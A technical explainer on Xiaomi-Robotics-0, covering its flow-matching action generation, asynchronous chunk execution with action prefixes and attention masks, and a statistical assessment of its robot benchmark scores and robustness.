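For each training example, Xiaomi takes the operator's chunk of movement, a, and a chunk of random numbers of the same size, ε. It blends them into a noisy action:

ã = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The number τ (tau) sets the proportions of noise and movement in the blend. At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it would be exactly the operator's movement. τ is unrelated to time on the robot's clock.

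As τ increases, the blend moves in a straight line from ε to a. Differentiating the formula with respect to τ gives the direction of that line:

u = a − ε

The DiT has to predict this direction without access to a or ε. It gets the noisy action ã, the value of τ, the joint readings s, and, through the KV cache, the images o and the instruction l. If v is its prediction, the loss is

L = ‖v(o, l, s, ã, τ) − (a − ε)‖²

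This is the squared difference between the predicted and the true direction, summed over all the numbers in the chunk. Black and colleagues print the direction as ε − a, but their rule for generating movements adds the predicted direction to the noise, which leads to the operator's movement only if the direction is a − ε.

An example with a single number shows how this works. Suppose the operator's value is 1.0 and the random number is −0.5. The direction is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. If training picks τ = 0.4, the noisy action is

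0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1

The DiT receives 0.1 and should output 1.5. If it outputs 1.2, the loss is (1.2 − 1.5)² = 0.09, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

On the robot there is no operator's value, only the noise. The model starts at −0.5 and predicts a direction. Xiaomi uses five steps, so the model moves one-fifth of the way before it predicts again. If it predicts 1.5 each time, every step adds 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3:

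−0.5 → −0.2 → 0.1 → 0.4 → 0.7 → 1.0

The model can partly correct its errors as it goes. Suppose its first prediction is 1.2 instead of 1.5, which moves the value to −0.26 instead of −0.2. The value now has 1.26 left to cover in the remaining 0.8 of the way, so the correct direction becomes 1.26 / 0.8 = 1.575. A well-trained DiT will predict something close to this because its inputs include the current value and τ.

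The real calculation does this for many numbers at once. If the model sets one value for each of the robot's twelve joints and two grippers, a chunk of 30 steps has 420 numbers, and each pass through the DiT shifts all of them.

### Why it takes several steps

A single step would be enough if the path from noise to movement were always straight. It is straight when only one movement fits the situation. But when there are two routes around a mug, pure noise contains no information about which one the operator took. Minimizing the squared error again leads the DiT to predict an average, so the first step goes roughly towards the middle.

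The later steps move the action away from the middle and toward one of the routes. For example, suppose the routes are at −1 and +1, equally common in the recordings, and the noisy action is 0.3 halfway through (τ = 0.5). The random number must have been −0.4 if the action came from the right-hand route, or 1.6 if it came from the left-hand route. Because 1.6 is much rarer in a normal distribution, the right-hand route is about 3.3 times as likely, and the DiT's prediction shifts to the right. The next step moves the value further right, which makes the right-hand route even more likely.

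The random starting number determines which route the robot takes, and the path from that number curves towards that route. Several short steps follow a curve more accurately than one long step. Xiaomi's model uses five steps where π0 uses ten, so its action network runs half as many times but follows the curve less closely.

Cai and colleagues follow π0 in choosing low values of τ more often than high ones, so the DiT trains more on actions that are mostly noise. Black and colleagues argue that most of the difficulty for a robot is at these low values. A caption such as "a dog" fits a huge range of pictures, so an image generator can begin with a vague average. A camera view of a half-folded towel allows far fewer movements, and the network has to identify them from the images. At high values of τ, the movement is nearly right and needs only small corrections.

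Xiaomi's training never uses a τ above 0.999. Leaving out higher values does no harm, because on the robot the DiT runs only at τ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

### What freezing the VLM protects, and what it costs

Xiaomi keeps the VLM's weights fixed, or "frozen", while the DiT learns. Training normally traces an error back through the whole model and adjusts every weight that contributed to it. But a new DiT has random weights, so its early errors carry little useful information about the VLM. Adjusting the VLM in response to those errors can damage what it has already learned.

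In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) showed this damage in Physical Intelligence's own π0, which they trained without such protection. When they told the robot to put a spoon into a bin, it grasped a piece of trash instead. In a table-clearing test, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as their protected model to reach similar performance.

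Freezing the VLM also has a drawback, because the DiT can use only what the VLM already represents. Driess and colleagues also tried freezing a VLM that had never trained on robot data, and performance fell as low as 0%. *MAPS* (2025) reports that, in simulation, freezing the language layers brought success close to zero on the SimplerEnv test suite and reduced it by up to 60% on LIBERO. Freezing only the image encoder generally helped. The language layers therefore seem to need robot training most, and Xiaomi's DiT uses the keys and values from those layers.

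These results are a good argument for training the VLM to predict movements before freezing it, as Xiaomi does, but they don't show that freezing it is harmless. If the VLM hasn't learned to represent some detail by then, such as a slight gap between two bricks, the DiT can't get it from the images any other way.

Driess and colleagues avoid freezing the VLM by training both networks at the same time but blocking the DiT-like action network's errors from reaching the VLM. The VLM learns about movement separately, by predicting actions as text-like tokens, which the robot doesn't need after training. This method lets the VLM keep improving while the action network learns, but adds about 20% to the computation during training. *LabVLA* (2026) uses it for a laboratory robot model that, like Xiaomi's, combines Qwen3-VL-4B with a DiT.

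Xiaomi gets much of the same protection by training the two networks one after the other. Cai and colleagues cite Driess and colleagues but don't compare the two methods, so it is unclear which would have produced the better robot model.

### Adapting the model to one robot

Post-training uses recordings from only one robot. In the simpler version, for synchronous execution, Xiaomi unfreezes both networks and continues training with the same flow-matching loss, so the DiT's errors are now used to update the VLM too. This is less risky than it would have been earlier, because the DiT already produces sensible movements and its errors are more informative.

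It also lets the VLM itself change, which freezing had prevented. If folding a towel depends on a detail that the VLM doesn't yet represent, the VLM can now learn to represent it. Xiaomi trained for 40,000 steps on the Lego task and 80,000 on the towel task, with 2,048 examples per step.

This phase uses no image-and-text data, so the model loses that protection against forgetting. Cai and colleagues tested the VLM's general abilities after pre-training but before this phase. After 80,000 training steps on towel folding, the model may well be worse at reading charts. That hardly matters for a robot that only folds towels, but it would matter for one that should also answer questions or follow unfamiliar instructions.

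With synchronous execution, the robot carries out a set number of steps from its chunk, then pauses for 80 milliseconds. During the pause, the model takes in new images and joint readings, the VLM fills a new cache, and the DiT turns fresh noise into the next chunk. Xiaomi's other version of post-training, for asynchronous execution, is meant to remove the pause.

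## How does the robot keep moving while the model computes?

Xiaomi removes the 80-millisecond pause between chunks by starting to compute the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. The two chunks then have to fit together, and most of Xiaomi's own contribution is in how it trains the model to join them.

### What the pauses cost

At 30 steps a second, each step lasts 33.3 milliseconds, so an 80-millisecond delay lasts 2.4 steps. The robot can only switch chunks between steps, so in practice the delay is three steps, or 100 milliseconds.

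A robot that stops while the model computes is idle for a larger share of the time when it executes fewer steps from each chunk. Suppose it executes 15, a number chosen only for illustration. It moves for 500 milliseconds and then waits for 80, so it is idle about 14% of the time. If it executed only five, it would check its cameras more often but be idle about a third of the time. If it executed all 30, it would be idle only 7% of the time, but more than a second would pass between one set of camera images and the next.

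Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) point out in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that pauses also make the robot move differently from the robot in the demonstrations, so it ends up in situations the model never trained on. For instance, an operator flings a towel in one motion, and if the robot stops halfway, the towel drops.

### Starting the next chunk early

In asynchronous execution, the robot carries on with the current chunk while the model computes the next one. With the same illustrative 15 steps, and with the steps in each chunk numbered from 0 to 29, the schedule looks like this:

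| Time | What the robot executes | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–500 ms | Steps 0–14 of chunk A | Nothing |
| 500–600 ms | Steps 15–17 of chunk A | Computes chunk B from images taken at 500 ms |
| 600–1,000 ms | Steps 3–14 of chunk B | Nothing |
| 1,000–1,100 ms | Steps 15–17 of chunk B | Computes chunk C from images taken at 1,000 ms |

Chunk B starts at 500 milliseconds, when its images were taken, so its steps 0, 1 and 2 cover the same period as steps 15, 16 and 17 of chunk A. That period is over by the time chunk B is ready, so the robot skips the first three steps of chunk B and starts at step 3.

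The unused steps at the end of chunk A are a reserve in case the computation takes longer than expected. *When to Switch* (2026) measured the effect of such a reserve on a real robot that also ran at 30 steps a second, and reports that the robot paused only when the delay was longer than the movements it had left. The robot went without a new command for a total of 2.11 seconds per episode with 234 milliseconds in reserve, and about 0.4 seconds with more than a second in reserve.

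Asynchronous execution removes the pauses, but on this schedule it barely shortens the robot's reaction time. If somebody moves the towel just after the cameras take their images at 500 milliseconds, the next images come at 1,000 and the robot responds at 1,100, 600 milliseconds after the change. A robot that waits for each chunk would take up to 660 milliseconds. To react much faster, the robot has to run the model more often. If it started a new computation every three steps, the longest reaction time would fall to about 200 milliseconds.

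### Why the chunks need a shared beginning

Each chunk starts from fresh random noise, so chunk A might take the gripper past the left side of a mug and chunk B past the right. If the robot switched from step 17 of chunk A to step 3 of chunk B, it would lurch sideways. Black, Galliker and Levine warn that averaging the two chunks doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason that averaging the operators' routes didn't work.

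To solve this, the model receives the steps that the robot is certain to carry out during the computation, which are steps 15, 16 and 17 of chunk A. They become the first three steps of chunk B, and the model generates the rest to follow on from them. These three steps are called the action prefix.

The prefix has to be at least as long as the delay. If it contained only steps 15 and 16 of chunk A, the model would generate its own version of step 2 in chunk B, and step 3 would continue from there. But the robot would execute step 17 of chunk A instead, so it would start step 3 from the wrong position.

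A longer prefix is safe but makes the robot slower to respond. With a prefix of six, steps 3 to 5 of chunk B would also be copies of old movements. The first movement based on the new images would be step 6, which comes 200 milliseconds after the cameras took them.

### Real-time chunking

The idea of fixing the committed movements comes from Physical Intelligence, which published it in June 2025 as real-time chunking (RTC). The method freezes the steps in the new chunk that are certain to happen and fills in the rest to match, much as image inpainting fills in the missing part of a photograph.

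RTC works on a model that has had no special training for it. At each flow-matching step, it first estimates what the finished chunk will be:

Â = A + (1 − τ)v

Here A is the current noisy chunk, v is the direction the model predicts, and τ is the progress from noise to movement. If one number in the chunk is 0.1 at τ = 0.4 and the predicted direction is 1.5, the estimate is 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.0. If the old chunk has 0.8 in that place, RTC adjusts the direction to bring the result closer to 0.8.

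RTC applies this correction at different strengths along the chunk. In the paper's example of a 16-step chunk, the first four steps are frozen and get the full correction. The next seven overlap with the old chunk but can still change, so the correction fades over them. The last five lie beyond the old chunk and get none. Black, Galliker and Levine added the fading correction because freezing a few steps often didn't stop the new chunk from switching to a different route.

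With RTC, robots performed the same motion 20% faster than with pauses and could light a match even with delays of more than 300 milliseconds. But each correction requires a backward pass through the network, which adds to the delay that RTC is meant to hide.

The company's second version, from December 2025, moves this work into training. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) take an operator's chunk and add noise to all but the first few steps, which stay clean (τ = 1) and serve as the prefix. The model learns to generate only the remaining steps. They vary the prefix length during training because real delays vary. On the robot, the committed movements serve as the prefix, and no correction is necessary.

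The new version reduced the delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds on a remote server. In simulation, it performed better than the old version at delays of two steps or more. On a real robot that made espresso and built cardboard boxes, the two versions performed about equally well, and both were faster than having the robot wait for the model to compute. The new version is less flexible because it uses only the fixed prefix and none of the old movements beyond it.

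### How a prefix can teach the wrong lesson

Xiaomi adopted the December method and found that the prefix gave the model a shortcut. At 30 steps a second, successive movements are very similar. If the last three steps moved the gripper to 0, 5 and 10 millimetres, then 15, 20 and 25 is a good guess for the next three, even without a camera image. This kind of guess is right for most of a recording, so training does little to discourage it. It goes wrong when the operator reacts to something, such as a missed grasp, which is when a robot most needs its cameras.

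Cai and colleagues blame this shortcut for a robot that kept repeating a failed towel fling. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) later saw a similar problem in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, where they trained their own models with prefixes, using 30-step chunks at 30 steps a second, like Xiaomi. In one example, the robot failed to pick up a bottle, and the next chunk, generated with a prefix, still carried the empty gripper to the bin. Without a prefix, the robot moved less smoothly but responded to the missed grasp.

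Allshire and colleagues also had a robot fold T-shirts with prefixes of different lengths. It completed 5 of 10 attempts with a prefix of four steps and 8 of 10 with a prefix of one, and the average time fell from 309 to 237 seconds. With so few attempts the difference could be luck, but it is consistent with Xiaomi's explanation. Allshire and colleagues consider a shorter prefix the simplest remedy. Xiaomi would need a faster model to use it, because its current model's delay already takes up three steps.

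Even without the shortcut, a model may repeat an action because it is imitating the operators accurately. Suppose half of the operators respond to a badly spread towel by flinging it again, the other half put it down and take a new grip, and each tends to stick with the same response. A model given only the current images would choose each response about half the time, but a model whose prefix comes from a fling will nearly always fling again.

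Zoellner, O'Mahoney and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment*, prove a general version of this. They compare a perfectly trained model that uses a prefix with a perfectly trained model that looks at the scene when the new chunk takes over. If the robot's movements have fully predictable effects and the cameras show everything relevant, the average difference between the two models' choices is

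I(U; O⁻, P | O⁺)

U is the next movement, P is the prefix, O⁻ is the observation at the start of the computation, and O⁺ is the observation when the new chunk takes over. The expression measures how much the earlier observation and the prefix reveal about the next movement once the current situation is known. It is zero only if operators choose each movement from the current situation alone, which people generally don't do. More training on the same recordings would not remove the difference.

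### Xiaomi's remedies

Xiaomi's first remedy makes the prefix easier to tell apart from the movements the model is generating. A transformer gives every token a position number, and the type of numbering Xiaomi uses (rotary position embedding, or RoPE) makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Xiaomi adds 10 to the position of every new movement. If the prefix occupied positions 2, 3 and 4, the first new movement would be at 15 instead of 5. That puts it 11 places from the last movement in the prefix, while the new movements remain next to each other.

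The second remedy is the Λ-shape attention mask. An attention mask is a rule about which tokens can take in information from which others. During pre-training, each movement step in the DiT can attend to all earlier steps. With a prefix in front, that would give the last step of the chunk the same direct access to the old movements as the first. The Λ-shape mask limits each new step to the steps shortly before it. With a prefix of three steps and a window of three, again for illustration, the rule works out as follows:

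| New step | Prefix steps it can attend to | New steps it can attend to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | None before it |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3, 4 |
| 6 | None | 3, 4, 5 |
| 7 | None | 4, 5, 6 |
| 29 | None | 26, 27, 28 |

Every new step can also attend to the images and the instruction (through the KV cache), the joint readings and the attention sink. In a drawing of the mask, these tokens form a vertical stripe and the moving window forms a diagonal one, and together they look like the Greek letter Λ. Cai and colleagues took the design from research on language models that process very long texts.

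The first few movements can therefore continue smoothly from the old chunk, while the later ones have to rely more on the cameras. Information from the prefix can still reach the later steps indirectly, so Cai and colleagues' claim that the mask forces them to attend to signals such as the images is a bit too strong. For example, step 5 takes in information from prefix step 2 in the DiT's first layer, and step 8 takes in some of that information from step 5 in the second. With a window of three steps, information from the prefix could reach step 29 this way in nine of the DiT's 16 layers.

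Each movement has to follow on from the one before, so some information must be relayed from step to step. The mask makes copying harder to learn but not impossible. Every step can, however, use the images directly in every layer.

Xiaomi's third remedy applies to training examples that have a prefix, and gives more weight to those where the model's predicted movements differ more from the operator's. Copying works well while the operator keeps moving in the same direction, so those examples have small errors. Suppose the error is 1 in 95 of 100 such examples and 10 in the other five, where the operator changes course. If the weights were proportional to the errors, those five examples would get 34% of the total weight instead of 5%.

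This should help the model learn from corrections, but a large error does not always mean the model was wrong. The operator may have made a mistake, or gone left around a mug when right was just as good, and re-weighting emphasizes those examples too.

Xiaomi also varies the prefix length at random between zero and six steps. Six steps cover a delay of 200 milliseconds, well above the 80 milliseconds that Xiaomi measured. Training with no prefix also helps, because a robot starting a task has no earlier chunk to continue and because the model has nothing to copy in those examples.

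The release page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* also describes randomly hiding some of the prefix during training. The last few prefix steps always stay visible because the new chunk needs them to join smoothly with the old one. The older steps mostly show the general direction of the movement, so hiding them makes it harder for the model to extend the old path.

### How good is the evidence for the mask?

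In Xiaomi's real-robot tests, its full set of remedies achieved higher throughput than the plain December method. This supports the combination, but it can't show how much the mask contributed. The gain might come mostly from the re-weighting, for example.

Xiaomi used the same training recipe again when it adapted its July model to new tasks. That model's VLM, like the February model's, learns to predict movements during training. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that the DiT performed worse when it could attend to the tokens for those predictions. The team again suspected copying, so it hid the tokens from the DiT.

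No independent test of the Λ-shape mask seems to have appeared by December 2026, and no paper seems to dispute it directly. The closest test is of a different mask in *FlashVLA* (2026). The model there works on several chunks at once, and its mask lets the later, noisier chunks attend to the earlier, cleaner ones. Cutting all connections between chunks lowered the success rate in asynchronous execution by about 10 percentage points. This suggests that a mask can hide too much, but Xiaomi's mask keeps the connection between neighboring steps.

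Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking*, took the opposite approach from Xiaomi by extending the old chunk's influence beyond the prefix and letting it fade gradually, much as the original RTC did. In simulation, the robot solved 80.9% of the tasks with a short fade and 81.5% with a plain prefix. A longer fade reduced abrupt changes in motion by 9.6% at long delays, but the robot solved only 78.1% of the tasks. On a real sorting task, the robot succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with a plain prefix and 8 of 10 with the fade.

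These results suggest that a stronger link to the old chunk makes motion smoother but leaves the robot less room to respond to its cameras. Xiaomi's mask is meant to provide both smoothness and responsiveness by making the link strong at the start of the chunk and weak later. The design is sensible, but support for it still comes mainly from this reasoning and Xiaomi's own tests of the whole system.

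### Other ways to deal with the delay

The prefix is one way to tell the model what will happen during the computation. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the model the position the robot will have reached when the new chunk starts. If the robot is at position s and still has movements a₁ and a₂ to make, the model receives s + a₁ + a₂ in place of s. The model then has much less to copy, because it gets a single future position instead of a series of movements.

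VLASH did well on fast tasks. A robot using it returned 11 of 20 ping-pong serves, while one using the original RTC returned none. Tang and colleagues did not compare VLASH on ping-pong with the December version of RTC, which avoids the extra delay and which Xiaomi built on.

VLASH still uses camera images from the start of the computation. *FutureRTC* (2026) found that correcting only the robot's position gave limited improvement at delays of 5 to 20 steps, and that predicting the later camera images helped much more. Xiaomi's remedies make the model rely more on its images without making them newer. At a delay of three steps, old images are probably a smaller problem than in those tests, unless something in the scene is moving quickly.

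Another approach, A2C2, adds a small network that uses the newest images at every step to correct the movement the large model has planned. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared it with VLASH and both versions of RTC. In a simulator of fast physical tasks with a delay of eight steps, A2C2 had a solve rate above 90%, compared with below 40% for simply switching chunks. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the original RTC performed best at delays of up to two steps, and A2C2 performed best at delays of four steps or more.

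The December version of RTC performed well in the physical tasks, but on LIBERO the success rate of one version fell from about 60% with no delay to 25% with a delay of 20 steps. The best method therefore depends on the task and the length of the delay, and a result at 20 steps is weak evidence of how a method would perform at Xiaomi's delay of three steps.

Zoellner and colleagues train an asynchronous model to reproduce what the original model would do after the prefix, instead of what the operator did. It prepares several continuations, and a small network picks one using the latest images. In RoboMimic, another simulated test, this method kept about 80% of the original model's success, roughly 30 percentage points more than existing asynchronous methods.

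Most asynchronous systems, including Xiaomi's, start the next computation after a fixed number of steps. *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes starting one when the scene changes, so that the robot doesn't have to wait for its next scheduled look at the towel.

The most direct answer is to make the model faster. Several results are available for the graphics card that Xiaomi used:

| Model and method | Time per chunk on an RTX 4090 | Steps to cover at 30 a second |
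|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 80 ms | 3 |
| π0.5 with the original RTC | 54.2 ms | 2 |
| π0.5 with VLASH | 32.3 ms | 1 |
| π0 with optimized software | Under 33 ms | 1 |
| TurboVLA | 31.2 ms | 1 |
| TurboVLA with optimized software | 7.4 ms | 1 |

The two π0.5 figures come from Tang and colleagues, who used one camera image where Xiaomi uses three, so the comparison favors π0.5. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) is the source for the optimized π0 figure. Physical Intelligence's own tests of π0 measured 73 milliseconds. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a much smaller model that needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory.

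The π0 result is the most relevant to Xiaomi because it suggests that better software could shorten the 80-millisecond computing time considerably without a smaller model. At 33 milliseconds, a prefix of one step would be enough, and that length worked better in the T-shirt test. At 7.4 milliseconds, a robot could wait for the model and, in the example with 15 steps per chunk, be idle for only about 1.5% of the time.

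Black, Galliker and Levine argue that speed alone won't solve the problem because the best models will keep growing. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) supports part of this argument. It estimates that computing time rises roughly in line with model size, and that a version of π0 with 16.7 billion parameters would not fit in an RTX 4090's memory. If the same held for Xiaomi's models, computing time for the largest version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, with 10.5 billion parameters, would be about 180 milliseconds on that card, or six steps, which is the longest prefix in Xiaomi's training.

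## What do its benchmark scores show?

Xiaomi tested the model on three public simulation benchmarks, LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv. In each one, a simulated robot attempts a fixed set of tasks and a program checks whether it succeeded. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* reports the highest average score on all three:

| Test | Xiaomi | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, tasks completed | 98.7% | 98.2% (EO-1) |
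| CALVIN, familiar environment, tasks in a row out of five | 4.80 | 4.67 (FLOWER) |
| CALVIN, new environment, tasks in a row out of five | 4.75 | 4.53 (FLOWER) |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, realistic images | 85.5% | 76.5% (EO-1) |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, varied images | 74.7% | 63.0% (EO-1) |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 79.2% | 72.7% (EO-1) |

EO-1 and FLOWER are both VLA models from 2025.

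### What the robot has to do

LIBERO has 40 tasks for a single arm, in four suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies where things are. In one task the robot must pick up the bowl that is next to a ramekin and put it on a plate, and in another it must do the same with the bowl in the middle of the table. The Object suite varies which item the robot must put in a basket, such as a can of soup or a bottle of ketchup. The Goal suite varies what the robot should achieve, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps. Xiaomi trained on demonstrations from all four suites, with the failed attempts removed.

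CALVIN has four simulated environments, A to D, each with a desk, a drawer, a sliding door and some blocks. The model gets a chain of five instructions, one after another, and its score is the number it completes before the first failure, averaged over 1,000 chains. All the tests take place in D. In the easier setting the model has trained in all four environments, and in the harder one only in A, B and C.

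SimplerEnv tests whether a model trained on recordings of real robots can control simulated copies of them. The Google robot has to pick up a Coke can, move one object near another, open and close drawers, and put an apple in a drawer. One version of this test makes the simulation look like the real scene, and the other varies its appearance. The WidowX arm has to stack blocks and put a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, and an eggplant in a basket.

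As is common practice, Xiaomi trained a separate version of the model for each set of training data, with one for LIBERO, two for CALVIN, and one for each SimplerEnv robot. The scores in the table therefore come from five versions and don't show that any single model can do all of these tasks. They do show that the pre-trained model adapts well, but Cai and colleagues don't report how a version without the robot pre-training would have scored, so it is unclear how much the pre-training helped.

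The simulations also reveal nothing about asynchronous execution, because a simulator normally waits while the model computes.

### Are the leads larger than chance?

Xiaomi's lead on LIBERO is small. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) describes the standard procedure as 50 attempts at each of the 40 tasks, or 2,000 in total. Xiaomi's scores on the four suites (98.8%, 100%, 98.8% and 97.2%) fit 494, 500, 494 and 486 successes out of 500, which add up to 1,974. A model with 98.2% would have 1,964 successes, so Xiaomi leads by ten attempts in 2,000.

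The standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, with n attempts each, is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For success rates of 98.7% and 98.2% over 2,000 trials each, the standard error of the difference is 0.39 percentage points. A lead normally has to be about twice the standard error, here 0.8 points, before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead here is half a point, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

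Xiaomi's true lead over EO-1 may be even smaller. *EO-1* (2025) reports an average of 98.2%, which Xiaomi repeats, but its four suite scores (99.7%, 99.8%, 99.2% and 94.8%) average 98.4%. EO-1 is ahead on the Spatial and Goal suites. Xiaomi's clearest advantage is 2.4 points on the Long suite, but with 500 attempts per model, even that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

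Choices that have little to do with a model's quality can also change its LIBERO score by more than half a point. *GenPA* (2026) tested seven snapshots from a single training run of another robot model, which scored from 97.65% to 98.95%. A developer who reports the best snapshot therefore gains most of a point. The number of movements the robot executes before it looks again matters far more. According to *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), π0.5's scores on the four suites differed by 7.2 to 14.4 points between executing five movements at a time and executing 50.

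CALVIN provides better evidence. The average number of tasks completed is the sum of the shares of chains that reach each stage. For Xiaomi in the new environment, that is

1.000 + 0.983 + 0.960 + 0.926 + 0.881 = 4.75

Xiaomi's model completed all five tasks in 88.1% of the chains, compared with 77.8% for FLOWER. The gap is about six standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Xiaomi's model also did almost as well in the new environment as in the familiar one.

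The lead in the familiar environment is less certain because FLOWER's printed numbers are inconsistent. Its five shares sum to 4.74, not the printed 4.67. If the shares are right, Xiaomi leads by 0.07 tasks instead of 0.13, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. In the new environment, FLOWER's shares sum to 4.49 instead of the printed 4.53, so using the sum would increase Xiaomi's lead.

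The WidowX test is much too small to separate the top models. Xiaomi's four scores are 95.8%, 62.5%, 75.0% and 83.3%, all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 attempts per task and 96 in total:

| Task | Xiaomi | Successes, if out of 24 | EO-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 95.8% | 23 | 63.6% |
| Carrot on plate | 62.5% | 15 | 54.5% |
| Stack blocks | 75.0% | 18 | 81.8% |
| Eggplant in basket | 83.3% | 20 | 90.9% |

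One attempt then changes a task's score by 4.2 points and the average by about one point. EO-1's scores are multiples of 1/11, so its developers probably made 11 or 22 attempts per task. Even with 22, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points, nearly as large as Xiaomi's 6.5-point lead. EO-1 also did better on two of the four tasks.

The leads on the Google robot, 9.0 and 11.7 points, are more convincing. Cai and colleagues don't give the number of attempts, but with about 150 per model, neither lead would be likely to be due to chance. Much of the advantage comes from putting the apple in the drawer, where Xiaomi's model succeeded 75.0% of the time with realistic images, compared with 52.8% for EO-1. With varied images, EO-1 scores best at picking up the can and moving objects together, so Xiaomi's higher average must come from the drawer tasks.

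### What "beat 30 models" means

When the model was released, Gasgoo reported that it had outperformed 30 others. That number matches Xiaomi's tables, which list 30 other models across the three benchmarks.

No rival appears in all three, though. EO-1 has no CALVIN score in the tables, FLOWER has no SimplerEnv score, and π0.5 appears only under LIBERO. Some of the 30 are also quite old, including Google's RT-1 from 2022. The claim is accurate if it means Xiaomi's model had the higher average in every comparison the tables allow, but most of those comparisons use only one benchmark.

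Most of the rivals' SimplerEnv scores are identical to those in *EO-1*, so Xiaomi evidently took them from earlier papers instead of running the models again. This is normal, but the models may have run under different conditions. SpatialVLA, for example, scores 34.4% on the WidowX test in *EO-1* and 42.7% in Xiaomi's report.

### How much does a high LIBERO score mean?

A LIBERO score of almost 100% is weak evidence of how well a robot would cope with anything new. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO tests models on the same tasks they were trained on, with the same objects, instructions and surroundings. Only the starting positions differ, and by a barely visible amount. A model can therefore do well by memorizing the movements.

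Zhou and colleagues tested for memorization by changing the scenes and instructions. After replacing a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, they told a model to put the dressing in the basket, and it grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the robot still reached for the spot where it had been. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. The model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction.

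OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all score well on the original LIBERO, but their success rates fell to zero or close to it under some of these changes. π0.5 did somewhat better than the other two. When objects were in new positions in the Goal suite, it succeeded in 38% of attempts, while the others never succeeded.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors, including the camera position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Moving the camera reduced π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, and changing the arm's starting position reduced it to 6.6%. Changing the lighting or background reduced it less.

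Most models also seemed to tolerate reworded instructions, but Fei and colleagues found that this was because the instructions had little effect on what the models did. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, did about as well on the Object suite with no instruction. When the instruction asked for a different item in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped to almost zero because the robot kept reaching for the original item.

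A model that fails on LIBERO probably has a serious problem, but scores above about 95% no longer help much in choosing between models.

### How Xiaomi's model handles changed conditions

Both papers appeared before Xiaomi-Robotics-0. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) later tested the LIBERO version of the model that Xiaomi released, along with five other models, on the original LIBERO benchmark, on LIBERO-Plus, and on LIBERO-Para, which rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. They ran each test three times.

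On the original LIBERO, Xiaomi's model scored 98.1% over 6,000 attempts, a little below Xiaomi's own figure but still the highest of the six. All six were within 1.6 points of each other. The differences were much larger once the conditions changed:

| Change | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 96.5% |
| Camera position | 40.2% | 70.6% |
| Arm's starting position | 55.6% | 75.1% |
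| Object layout | 75.9% | 86.5% |
| Image noise | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| Background | 90.4% | 95.8% |
| Lighting | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Average of these six changes | 73.9% | 85.3% |
| Reworded instruction (LIBERO-Para) | 75.7% | 71.3% |

Xiaomi's model fell from first place to fifth of six. It did worst when the camera was moved. If the camera stays in one place during training, a model can learn to match each position of a bowl in the image with a particular reach. After the camera moves, the same reach goes to the wrong place. π0.5 has the same weakness to a smaller degree, perhaps because it trained on more varied data.

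With reworded instructions, Xiaomi's model came second of the six but still lost 22 points. Wang and colleagues label the model's results "pending verification" and leave them out of their strict comparisons, so the exact numbers are provisional. But small differences in procedure probably don't explain a 30-point gap under camera changes.

Other models have caught up on the original benchmark since February. *ThinkWAM* (2026) reports 1,974 successes in 2,000 attempts, the same total that Xiaomi's scores imply, and *MachEmbodied-U0* reports 99.0%. By late 2026, the leading models scored around 99%. A difference of one percentage point on this benchmark equals 20 attempts.

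Scores on LIBERO-Plus still differ between models. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, 2.1 points above π0.5, and *MachEmbodied-U0* reports 82.5%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a version of another model, ABot-M0, which scored only 96.75% on the original LIBERO. Xiaomi's model appears to be well behind at 73.9%, though the comparison is not exact because the other averages also include reworded instructions.

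### Did the model keep its vision-language skills?

Xiaomi also tested whether the VLM could still answer questions about pictures after pre-training on robot data. It used ten benchmarks, with about 40,500 questions in total, and compared the result with the original Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct:

| Test | What it asks about | Xiaomi | Original Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | Physical situations for robots | 40.8 | 40.0 |
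| SEED | Details and spatial relations | 78.6 | 78.8 |
| POPE | Whether an object is in the picture | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| AI2D | Scientific diagrams | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| MMBench | A broad mix of skills | 84.4 | 88.7 |
| MME | Perception and reasoning | 81.8 | 87.1 |
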